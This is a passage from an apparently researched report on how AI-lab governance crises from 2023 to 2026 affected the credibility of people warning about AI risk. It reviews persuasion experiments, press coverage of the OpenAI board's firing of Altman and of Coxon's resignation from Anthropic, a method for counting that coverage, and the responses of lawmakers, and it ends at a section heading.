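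Experiments on other subjects had similar results. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), people read the same policy argument, either labelled as the work of an AI model or a human expert, or left unattributed. The AI label did not make it less persuasive. In *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, Horne showed 2,049 people warnings from a social media platform, other users, fact checkers or AI about false information. All four kinds of warning lowered trust in the false information, and the AI warnings lowered it slightly more than the others.

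The speaker could still matter a good deal, because neither the scientist nor the journalist stood to gain or lose by the message, and the journalist was only passing on scientists' findings. The arguments over Altman, Amodei and Coxon are mainly about motive. A better experiment would have an insider, an academic, a campaigner and an executive give the same warning about AI, but none of these studies did that.

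*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Family Studies, reports on a survey of almost 6,200 Americans. The survey showed voters quotations about AI from Altman, the investor Marc Andreessen, the White House adviser David Sacks, Senator Josh Hawley and Pope Leo XIV, with the names removed. The institute reports that voters agreed most with the Pope's words and next most with Hawley's. Because the survey didn't show the names to a random half of the sample, it couldn't measure how much each name would raise or lower agreement.

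*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, provides some evidence about executives from focus groups. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about a message as they hear it. In July 2026 the firm told separate groups of liberals and conservatives to worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the August groups, the firm replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the Hugging Face break-in. This message was much more persuasive, and the talk of future catastrophe no longer came across as fearmongering.

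The comparison was not randomised. The firm changed other parts of the script between rounds, gave no sample sizes, and was looking for a message that would win support for safety rules. Still, the result helps explain why conservatives in the polls were no more worried about extinction in September 2026 than in 2023. Most participants in the groups had not heard of the break-in beforehand. Conservatives may find a system incident persuasive when somebody explains it to them, but most had not had it explained.

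### Speakers who argue against their own interest

*On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (Walster, Aronson and Abrahams, 1966) is the classic study of how a speaker's apparent motive affects persuasion. Students read an interview in which either a convicted criminal or a respected public official argued about how much power courts should have. The criminal persuaded nobody when he called for weaker courts, but he was about as persuasive as the official when he called for stronger ones. The students evidently reasoned that he must believe in a proposal that would hurt him.

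Later work supports and further explains the idea. In *Causal Inferences about Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change*, Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) found that when a speaker takes a position listeners would not expect from his background or audience, they think him less biased and tend to believe the facts led him to it. In *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (2017), Berinsky tested ways to correct the rumour that Barack Obama's health law would create "death panels". A correction from a Republican, who had a political reason to let the rumour stand, could persuade people in both parties.

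An insider who gives up shares, or risks losing them, is much like the criminal who argues for stronger courts. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports people in his position, says he risked about $2 million in equity, 85 percent of his family's wealth. Coxon gave up his equity when he left Anthropic. If the laboratory findings carry over, both men should have seemed more honest than someone who gave the same warning with nothing at stake.

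The benefit depends on the audience knowing what the speaker stood to lose, which a headline about a resignation may leave out. The benefit also applies only to the speaker's honesty. Kokotajlo's willingness to risk $2 million is good evidence that he means what he says, but it's no evidence that his forecasts are right. An opponent can always suggest another motive, such as fame or loyalty to a movement. OpenAI's lawyer did this when she asked about Toner's ties to Open Philanthropy.

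A chief executive's warnings about his own product are harder to judge, because a warning that frightens customers may also impress investors. Amodei has told Congress that AI could help people make biological weapons within two or three years, and has said it may eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Both warnings appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025).

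After Altman testified to the Senate in May 2023, Dunn argued in *Why Big Tech pretends AI is dangerous* that executives' warnings about AI only prove their company's power to investors. He recalled that Facebook's shares rose 4.5 percent on the day in 2018 when Zuckerberg had to answer senators' questions about threats to democracy. The comparison is weak because Zuckerberg was defending his company against an accusation, and investors may have been relieved that the hearing went well. But some people do hear executives' warnings as Dunn does, and about a quarter of Americans in Politico's poll agreed that such statements were marketing. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei has denied being responsible for the public's sense of doom but acknowledged that there are trust issues.

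An executive's position is more like that of Walster's criminal when he asks for something that would cost his company money. Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown qualifies, unless listeners suspect that a slowdown would hurt his competitors more.

### Whether advocacy and personal conduct cost credibility

*Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (Kotcher, Myers and colleagues, 2017) tested whether scientists lose standing when they campaign, as they often worry they will. In the experiment, 1,235 Americans each saw one of six posts by a fictional climate scientist, ranging from a plain report of a finding to a call for a particular policy. His credibility was equally high in five versions, including one in which he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. It fell only when he recommended building more nuclear power stations. Trust in climate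 scientists as a group did not differ between the versions.

So advocacy seems to do little damage to a person's credibility unless the proposal is unpopular. On this evidence, Hinton and Bengio could call for safety testing, which most voters support, without losing much credibility, but they would risk losing more by calling for a permanent ban.

Taking a side in party politics is riskier than asking for a policy without naming a party, as Kotcher's scientist did. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) describes an experiment with 4,260 Americans, some of whom learned that the scientific journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden in 2020. Trump supporters who learned this trusted the journal much less, and Biden supporters hardly trusted it more.

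Hypocrisy also clearly damages credibility. In *Statements about climate researchers' carbon footprints affect their credibility and the impact of their advice*, Attari, Krantz and Weber (2016) told large online samples about a researcher who urged people to save energy. Participants who heard that the researcher had a large carbon footprint found the advice much less credible and were less inclined to follow it. The same team reported in 2019 that a large footprint also reduced support for the policies a researcher recommended, and that researchers regained most of their lost credibility if they changed their habits.

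An executive who says AI could kill everyone but keeps building it is in a similar position to a climate researcher who flies to conferences, but has a defence that the researcher lacks. Amodei can argue that others would build the technology anyway, and that it is better to have a careful company at the front than a careless one. It is unclear how many people accept this argument, but Coxon did not, and his resignation is the kind of change in behaviour that restored credibility in Attari's experiments.

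### Forgetting who gave the warning

The AI experiments mostly measured opinions within minutes or hours. Older research followed people for longer and found that the speaker's influence can wear off. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave students articles on subjects such as whether anyone could yet build a nuclear-powered submarine. Some students believed the submarine article came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others believed it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Immediately after reading, the net share of students who had moved towards an article's view was about 23 percent for trusted sources and 7 percent for distrusted ones. Four weeks later the gap had disappeared, because agreement with the trusted sources had fallen and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen.

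Psychologists call that delayed rise the *sleeper effect*. The usual explanation is that people remember the argument longer than their reason to doubt it. The effect has been hard to reproduce. Gillig and Greenwald repeatedly failed to find it in 1974 and asked in their title whether it was time to lay it to rest. In 1988 Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues produced it reliably, but mainly when people read the message before learning that its source was untrustworthy. In 2004 Kumkale and Albarracín pooled the available experiments and found that the order mattered in the same way, and that the message also had to make a strong impression initially.

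The credit or discredit that people gain in a governance crisis may therefore fade among those who are not following closely. The respect Coxon earned by giving up his shares should fade faster than his message. Someone who read a detailed argument about AI risk in 2022, and only later learned that its author belonged to the movement that FTX had embarrassed, is in roughly the situation that produces a sleeper effect, unlike someone who distrusted effective altruists from the start. News coverage also makes forgetting less likely, since every new article about a person reminds readers what they thought of them.

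### A board that would not explain itself

The single sentence about candour that OpenAI's directors published in November 2023 is unlikely to have produced a sleeper effect, even if everyone had forgotten within a month who wrote it.

Silence itself probably harmed the directors. *Hiding personal information reveals the worst* (John, Barasz and Norton, 2016) reports seven experiments on people who withhold answers to awkward questions. Observers trusted these people less, and often preferred someone who admitted to bad behaviour. The people who kept quiet did not foresee this. Observers reacted this way when people had chosen to withhold the information, which suggests that the directors would have done better to say so if their lawyers had forbidden them to speak.

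These experiments concerned individuals in situations such as dating and job applications, so they are only a rough guide to a corporate board. The board's opponents were also vocal that week, and none of the seven experiments reproduces that.

### Rival messages and lawmakers

In most experiments on AI warnings, people hear only one side. Outside experiments, someone who reads about Coxon's resignation may also hear a senator dismiss such warnings as alarmism. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, Chong and Druckman (2007) found that arguments that sway people when presented alone can cancel out when people hear both sides, and that when one argument is stronger, it tends to win. The effects Hoes and Gilardi measured may therefore be larger than the effect of any warning made during a public dispute.

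Informed people can change their views very little after long exposure to opposing ones. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project in April and May 2023 that brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. The median sceptic's estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six of the concerned group lowered their estimates, and three of those six credited the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, rather than the debate.

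Lawmakers are more like these participants than like the online volunteers in most experiments. They hear from both sides for months, often know the speakers personally, and must consider voters, donors and party leaders. A quarter-point change on a five-point scale among volunteers is therefore weak evidence of whether a senator will meet Coxon or return Altman's calls.

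## How the news covered the crises

Hardly anyone outside the AI companies saw a governance crisis firsthand, so most people learned about Altman, Toner or Coxon from journalists, who chose whom to quote and whom to blame. Researchers have often measured how the press covers AI in general but have paid much less attention to its coverage of the crises.

### What researchers have counted

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) analysed 5,846 articles that 18 popular English-language news sites published in the six months before ChatGPT's release and the six months after. Software labelled each sentence that mentioned AI with "frames", or types of situation, such as a statement or a warning. The share of labels that were warnings tripled after the release. Two people also read 400 sentences about danger and judged AI to be the source of the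 danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two-thirds of the later ones.

Some of that increase came from stories about AI-assisted fraud, and some from mentions of vague threats that the journalist did not explain. The later six months also included the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, so ChatGPT was not the only possible cause.

Extinction made up a small part of press coverage of AI. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to sort the harms reported in 16,312 articles from 27 countries. About half of the articles covered societal risks such as job losses and political deception, and a third covered legal risks such as privacy violations and discrimination. Only 7.2 percent, or about 1,180 articles, covered existential risks, including human extinction and loss of control over AI. These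 were less than 3 percent of the 42,853 articles about AI in the full collection, most of which reported no harm. Right-leaning outlets covered existential risks somewhat more often than left-leaning ones, in 9.1 percent of articles compared with 6.8 percent.

In Sweden, the warnings came from a small group of people. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, read 74 opinion articles about AI from Swedish newspapers. Eleven made a long-term or existential risk part of their main argument, and academics wrote or co-wrote ten of those. One mathematician wrote or co-wrote four of the eleven. Politicians and nonprofits wrote none, nor did computer scientists, who preferred to write about immediate risks. If other countries are similar, the way the press portrays risk advocates may depend on a few people, and a crisis that embarrasses one of them could change that portrayal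 a great deal.

Coverage was becoming more negative before OpenAI's board acted. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found largely positive coverage that emphasized economics. According to the Hertie School, a later study found that 46 percent of articles about generative AI were negative and that positive coverage had declined. A hostile article from late 2023 may therefore reflect this trend as much as the crisis.

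Several studies include November 2023 in the period they cover:

| Study | Articles | Period | Includes November 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryazanov and colleagues | 5,846 | May 2022–May 2023 | No |
| Bruinsma and colleagues | 74 | January 2000–25 October 2023 | No |
| Xian and colleagues | 24,827 | January 2018–18 November 2023 | Only up to the day after the firing |
| Allaham and colleagues | 42,853 | January 2022–October 2024 | Yes |
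| Anthis and colleagues | 371,312 | January 2018–June 2024 | Yes |

*Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) includes articles only up to the second day of the crisis. Allaham's team collected articles from the whole crisis, but their main results combine nearly three years of news.

Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, come closest to measuring the effect of Altman's firing. Their software grouped words that newspapers use in similar contexts. In OpenAI's group, the words closest to the company's name included "ousted" and "altman". The firing had therefore become a large part of how newspapers wrote about OpenAI, but the grouping does not show whether the newspapers took the board's side. None of these studies measured whom the press blamed, and none covers the events of 2026.

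### Whom the press blamed in November 2023

Without a count, the best available evidence comes from reading individual articles. Most of those discussed here are opinion pieces, so they show which explanations were circulating but not how common each one was.

The first reports on 17 November identified no obvious culprit. AllSides' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Ousted From Company by Board of Directors* compared outlets across the political spectrum and found that they consistently treated the firing as unexpected. The same evening, a briefing listed in The Information's *OpenAI’s PR Challenge* suggested that a split over AI safety could explain the firing.

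By Monday 20 November, several writers were blaming effective altruism. Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, said it was hard to know how much the movement had contributed, but expected the affair to make it even less popular. He quoted Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, who wrote that if this was an "EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had destroyed $80 billion of value. ("Decel" is an insult for people who want to slow technology down.) *Effective Altruism Contributed To The Fiasco At OpenAI*, a column in Forbes, traced the board's concern about safety to the movement's "outsized influence" in Silicon Valley. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that campaigns against regulation, posted an extract from the column.

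Vinod Khosla, whose firm had invested in OpenAI, wrote in The Information that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism could have delayed enormous benefits from AI, such as free doctors for everyone. The harshest of these pieces, The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI's Sam Altman Firing Fiasco*, claimed that "a tiny group of doomsayers hijacked OpenAI".

After Altman's return, more writers blamed money and weak governance. *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* (Guest and Meaker, 2023) noted that, earlier that year, Altman had said the board could fire him. It quoted Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who co-founded effective altruism: "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad". Ord added that if the board had been powerless all along, it was probably good for people to find out. David Shrier of Imperial College Business School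 called the affair "a colossal failure of governance".

Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* blamed "a conspiracy of extremely rich people" for defeating a nonprofit whose decision they disliked. According to the public relations firm MWW, the ethicist Ann Skeet argued in Fortune that the directors might have been dysfunctional but had made the right choice.

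The shift makes sense because Altman's return changed what writers had to explain. While he was out, they wanted to know why the directors had fired him, and the directors' ties to effective altruism were a possible answer. Once he was back, writers wanted to know why a board with full legal authority had lost, so they looked to investors and staff. But the shift was incomplete. Jayakumar (2023), in *How a Fervent Belief Split Silicon Valley*, reproduced a Wall Street Journal summary that credited effective altruism with influence over the firing and described Altman's return as the limit of that influence.

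Blaming investors did not always mean believing warnings about AI. Guest and Meaker also quoted Rayid Ghani, a Carnegie Mellon professor, who called Altman's talk of AI destroying humanity "total BS" and a distraction from job losses and discrimination.

### What the writers knew at the time

The writers who blamed effective altruism had good evidence of the directors' connections to the movement but little evidence of their motives. OpenAI's spokesman told the news site VentureBeat that none of the directors were effective altruists. The Daily Beast's writer rebutted this fairly well by pointing out that McCauley sat on the British board of the Centre for Effective Altruism and that Toner had spoken at the movement's conferences.

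The inference from connection to motive had much weaker support. By 20 November, writers had only the directors' sentence about candour and the statements by Lightcap and Shear. The Daily Beast used Lightcap's denial of malfeasance to dismiss the directors' stated reason as a "false pretext". It quoted several of Shear's earlier remarks about the danger of AI but left out his denial that safety was the cause, which contradicted the article's main argument.

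Scientific American made a similar leap when it conceded that nobody knew why the directors had fired Altman, but still attributed the firing to a conflict between the company's nonprofit and for-profit sides. In later sworn testimony, the directors mainly described a loss of trust in Altman, which doesn't support either account of their motives very well.

Reporters also had competing theories about the crisis at OpenAI. In *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (30 November 2023), the journalism magazine CJR reviewed these theories, including the rumours about Q* and a power struggle in which Altman had reportedly tried to remove Toner from the board. CJR noted that several sources had cast doubt on the Q* theory, but still concluded that those who wanted to develop AI faster appeared to have won.

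Blaming investors explained the board's defeat better than it explained the board's decision. Lovely pointed out in *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* that the firing had derailed a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at $86 billion. Some employees who threatened to leave may have acted out of loyalty or confusion, but many also had money at stake.

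### When the person who warns becomes the story

In November 2023 journalists wrote about the directors themselves because the directors had not published a warning to examine. *Fortune* ran a profile of Sutskever by Mollman (2023) the day after the firing. Roberts and the Daily Beast's writer repeated a report from *The Atlantic* that Sutskever had once burned a wooden effigy representing an AI with the wrong goals. The Daily Beast's writer also mentioned Georgetown University's links with China, because Toner worked there. By 7 December, Robison (2023) described Toner as a lesser-known director who had quickly gained an unflattering reputation online.

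Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* argues that effective altruism and the related rationality movement shape the discussion of AI risk, and that journalists usually say too little about these connections and should tell their readers about them. Many journalists did so during the crisis at OpenAI. Readers have a legitimate interest in a speaker's connections, but those connections cannot show whether the speaker is right.

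In May 2024, journalists could report specific criticisms of OpenAI, based on Leike's complaint about safety and the terms of the company's exit agreements. The agreements were OpenAI's own documents, so the criticism did not depend only on Leike's account. Much of the blame fell on OpenAI and Altman, who had to explain what he knew about the agreements. No content analysis in the table covers that month separately, so it is unclear how many articles also discussed Leike's connections or motives.

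Headlines about Coxon's resignation in September 2026 emphasized his warning over his name. MPR News used "Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development", and Nolan's article had a similar headline quoting his phrase "gambling with our lives". Neither headline mentioned effective altruism. Reporters could also call other insiders. Hubinger and Marks, who were staying at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon, whereas nearly all of OpenAI's staff had opposed the board in 2023. The coverage also included Coxon's personal circumstances, but the loss of his equity, which Mills reported, worked in his favour. Much of the blame in these stories fell on the race between AI companies, which Coxon had described.

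The coverage in October 2026 depended more on who had spoken. On 1 October, before the three dismissed researchers had published their letter, CBS News ran the headline "OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information". This was OpenAI's version, attributed to the company. After the researchers had given their side, Chan's report for the Associated Press called the dismissals a "dispute over AI risks". The later headline left open who was to blame but made safety the subject. Two headlines cannot establish a pattern, but they suggest that people who stay silent are worse off for it, as OpenAI's directors probably were.

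It is harder to compare how long the coverage lasted. GDELT Project's *Tracking Media Coverage Of OpenAI On TV News Over The Past Year* found that Altman's removal produced the largest burst of cable news coverage of him or OpenAI in a year. Business channels mentioned them more than general news channels did, although Fox Business was almost level with CNN. MWW observed that by the following week the intense attention had "largely died down". More events followed Coxon's resignation, including his colleagues' statements, lawmakers' calls for new rules and Amodei's essay. These probably prolonged the coverage, but they also make it hard to tell which articles were still about Coxon.

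### How to count the coverage

A reader with access to a newspaper archive could settle much of this. The procedure below combines methods from the content analyses.

1. **Fix the dates and outlets in advance.** The same fourteen days after each crisis first became public would give comparable periods, such as 17–30 November 2023 and 8–21 September 2026. The outlets should also stay the same. In a study of six countries, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, could retrieve only 17.5 percent of the articles they had identified, partly because of paywalls. A count with that gap could miss the Wall Street Journal's article on effective altruism. An archive such as ProQuest, which Anthis's team used, contains many subscription newspapers.

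2. **Choose search terms that do not decide the answer.** A search for "OpenAI" together with "fired", "ousted", "resigned" or "dismissed" would find relevant articles whatever their explanation. Adding "effective altruism" would guarantee that the movement appeared in the results. A separate search for each central person's name would catch articles that the first search missed.

3. **Remove duplicates and press releases.** Ryazanov and colleagues discarded 4,827 complete or near-complete duplicates from the 15,539 articles they had retrieved. About an eighth of the articles in the dataset that Xian and colleagues used came from PR Newswire and Business Wire, which mainly distribute company announcements. Reprints should stay in a count of how much readers saw, but each article should appear only once in a count of how journalists explained a crisis.

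4. **Count all AI stories as well.** The number of AI articles per month in the news sites that Ryazanov's team studied rose from 132 before ChatGPT to 842 after it. Suppose the chosen outlets published 100 articles about one crisis among 500 on AI, and 200 about a later crisis among 2,000. The later crisis got twice as many articles but only half the share, 10 percent instead of 20.

5. **Have two people read a random sample.** For each article, they should separately record whom the writer presents as the source of the warning, whether the headline and opening concern the danger or the person, and whom the writer blames, with "nobody" as an option. They should also separate news from opinion. With 200 articles from each crisis, the margin of error for a percentage would be at most about seven points.

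6. **Compare the counts with search data.** Google Trends shows how often people search for a term relative to its peak. Ryazanov's team found that their article counts followed much the same pattern as searches. If articles about a resignation increase and searches do not, editors may be more interested than their readers.

The readers' agreement needs a correction for chance. Suppose that 90 percent of articles blame nobody and the other 10 percent blame effective altruism. Two people who assigned labels at random in those proportions would still agree 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

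α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

In this example, the observed and expected disagreement are both 18 percent, so alpha is zero. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and researchers usually consider anything above 0.8 good. Xian's team reached 0.88 when two people assigned topics to groups of articles. Blame would be harder to code, because a writer can imply it.

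A language model could process far more articles, but it might not classify them well enough. Allaham and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 1,060 harms that people had already classified. Its average score across all categories was 0.60, where 1 is perfect, and the team kept only the six categories in which it found at least 70 percent of the relevant harms. Bruinsma's team also tried a model on their Swedish articles and found that it did not classify risks reliably. It would be sensible to use a model to find relevant articles and have people decide whom each article blames.

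Altman was already famous, and people search for him for many reasons, so only the increase above his usual search volume is informative. Hardly anyone outside the field would have searched for Coxon before he resigned, so the effect of his resignation is easier to see in search data.

### Why a lot of coverage does not mean a lot of trust

The number of articles about a crisis measures its salience. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw argued in 1972 that the news media have much more influence over what people think about than over what they think. Bruinsma and colleagues describe more recent Swedish research that supports the claim about what people think about. People in that research came to regard issues as more important over time if the traditional news media covered them more.

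A count of articles about the firing doesn't measure credibility, because articles can raise or lower it. The count would include both the Daily Beast's attack on the "doomsayers" and Skeet's defence of the board's choice, which would probably have opposite effects on a reader's trust in Toner. Searches for her name are equally ambiguous, since people look up both those they admire and those they have just heard accused of something.

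Heavy coverage may not make someone widely known. Altman's firing dominated a year of cable news about OpenAI, yet nearly a third of the adults in Verasight's April 2026 survey were not familiar with him. Many of them cannot have formed a view of Toner or Sutskever, who were less prominent.

Counting hostile and friendly articles separately would help, but it would still measure what journalists wrote, not what readers believed. A reader who distrusts the Daily Beast might think better of Toner after reading its article. Measuring the effect on credibility would require a survey that asks the same people, before and after a crisis, how honest and competent they think Toner is and which news outlets they use.

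## What politicians and officials said and did

Since 2023, politicians have often changed what they said within days of a governance crisis, but they have changed the law slowly or not at all. A law is the best evidence that a crisis changed what a government was willing to do, because statements are easy to make and many bills never pass.

### Governments were already acting in late 2023

Governments had begun to respond to warnings about AI before OpenAI's board fired Altman. On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that made developers of the most powerful models share safety test results with the federal government. Two days later, the British government opened its summit at Bletchley Park, where countries including the United States and China signed a declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain also set up an AI Safety Institute to test new models.

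Other politicians were reluctant to regulate AI. On 16 November, the day before the firing, Viscount Camrose, the British minister for AI, said the government would not legislate on AI in the short term. In Brussels, talks on the EU's AI Act had stalled because France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT.

Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators, cited the turmoil at OpenAI as a reason for binding rules. He told Reuters it showed that Europe could not rely on voluntary agreements brokered by visionary leaders. His argument did not depend on whether the directors had been right about Altman. In December the negotiators agreed on binding duties for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most powerful. But Parliament had wanted binding rules since the summer, so Benifei was using the crisis to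 support an existing position, and there is little sign that it decided the outcome.

British officials treated the crisis mainly as a matter of competition. On 8 December 2023 the Competition and Markets Authority asked for comments on whether Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI amounted to a merger, citing recent changes in how OpenAI was run. Ministers kept to their existing plan. In February 2024 they accepted that every country would eventually need laws on AI, but they proposed none.

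The US Congress had left for Thanksgiving before the firing and passed no law in response to it. Risk advocates kept their access to senators. On 6 December, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held a private forum on doomsday scenarios and invited Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Schumer's series of forums had begun in September, so the December meeting shows only that he did not drop the subject.

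Such access was already controversial. In September 2023, Politico reported that people with ties to effective altruism were influencing the British government's plans for AI. In October it reported that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics accused these advisers of distracting policymakers from present harms. Their defenders could answer that Congress had few staff who understood AI, and that the fellows took instructions from the offices they worked in.

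In mid-December, Republican and Democratic leaders of the House science committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that was about to fund AI safety research. They complained about the quality of research in the field and about how the agency would choose whom to fund. The letter is the best evidence that the field had a credibility problem in Congress that winter. But OpenAI's board can't be blamed for much of that problem, because the letter was about research standards, and the criticism of advisers funded by effective altruists had begun before the board fired Sam Altman.

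### Former employees in front of senators

The departures from OpenAI in May 2024 gave politicians new sources of information about AI companies. On 4 June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, to create an anonymous way of raising concerns with directors, regulators and outside experts, and to promise not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. They explained that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and that no law yet covered many of the risks that worried them.

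In July, five senators led by Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, wrote to ask Altman about safety and the treatment of employees who speak out. On 17 September, a Senate subcommittee heard from Toner and from William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed the letter. Senators treated Toner as an expert on AI companies despite her part in the failed attempt to remove Altman. But they were a sympathetic audience, as the subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, had proposed licensing advanced AI models two months before Altman was fired.

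In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with sponsors from both parties. It would protect AI employees who report a serious danger to the public even if their company has broken no law, which is close to what the letter's signatories had asked for. The bill had not become law by 16 September 2026, when a coalition including the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote to Senate leaders about AI legislation and listed whistleblower protections among the measures that deserved Congress's attention (ARI, 2026).

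### California's veto and its second attempt

Insiders had more effect in California. In February 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill aimed at models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and it would have let the state sue them if their carelessness led to a disaster. Leike and the others left OpenAI after the bill was introduced, so it was not a response to their complaints, but former employees joined the debate over it.

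OpenAI opposed the bill that August. Saunders and Kokotajlo, citing their time at the company, questioned its sincerity in an open letter. They wrote that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation and now opposed it when a real law was within reach. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California, including Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley, asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill.

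Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their cost and computing power rather than how people used them, so it could give the public false confidence while missing smaller but dangerous systems. He also wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He accepted much of the advocates' concern but rejected their remedy, so his veto is weak evidence that he doubted their credibility.

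Exactly one year later, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents to the state. They must also give employees an anonymous way to report dangers and may not retaliate against certain staff who do so. The law is much milder than SB 1047 because it mainly requires disclosure.

SB 53's whistleblower rules are also narrow. They cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, and they protect reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the relevant power. They probably would not have protected Coxon, who researched how to train models and published his warning on X. It is less clear whether they would have protected Korbak, who worked on safety but was in contact with METR, an evaluator that is neither a public authority nor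 part of OpenAI.

### Washington turned against AI safety in 2025

Donald Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on AI soon after returning to office in January 2025. On 11 February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He also said that when a large, established company asks for safety rules, officials should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. The same month, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

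A new president and competition with China explain these changes better than OpenAI's boardroom fight fifteen months earlier.

In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, championed the idea in the Senate, which rejected it 99 to 1 (The News International, *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress*, 2026). Many senators wanted to protect state laws on children's safety or artists' rights, so the vote does not show that all 99 feared human extinction. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

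### The first response to Coxon

When Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, Congress had not passed a general law on AI safety. Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) reported that within three days, dozens of members, mostly Democrats but also a handful of Republicans, had called for urgent action. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who had already co-sponsored a bill to require an off switch in AI systems, was more cautious. He wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for prudent policymaking.

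House leaders showed no such urgency. The House had only four days left in session before a six-week recess lasting until after the November elections. Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, planned a vote on a narrow data center bill, but nothing broader on AI. Many Democrats talked about what they would do in 2027 if they won a majority, which let them take the warning seriously without having to act on it yet.

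A Democrat who was the party's highest-ranking member on a House or Senate committee, speaking anonymously to Solender, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The lawmaker also said Congress needed a better grasp of AI and supported a select committee, partly because it would save the lawmaker's own staff from having to learn the subject. Nobody knows how many other Democrats privately think Coxon was wrong, since they have little to gain by saying so publicly.

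In the Senate, the party leaders were more active. Two days after Coxon's post, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, said he spoke with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on the evening of 12 September, after Amodei and other executives had called for more oversight (Associated Press, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, 2026). The same article quotes Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, on his colleagues, saying "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment".

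Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz were working on a draft that would give AI developers a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. According to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026), the commerce secretary could demand proof of those steps and send government auditors to test the companies' products. The negotiators were also discussing a role for federal courts when the government wanted to block an unsafe model. The same part of the draft would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on some AI risks.

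The News International wrote on 12 September that Cruz was already co-sponsoring this legislation, but the senators had not agreed on a bill. On 29 September, nineteen days after Gold reported momentum, Cruz and Klobuchar said that their talks were at a standstill and that no committee would take up a bill before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said he was frustrated.

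### Senators cited the break-in more than the resignation

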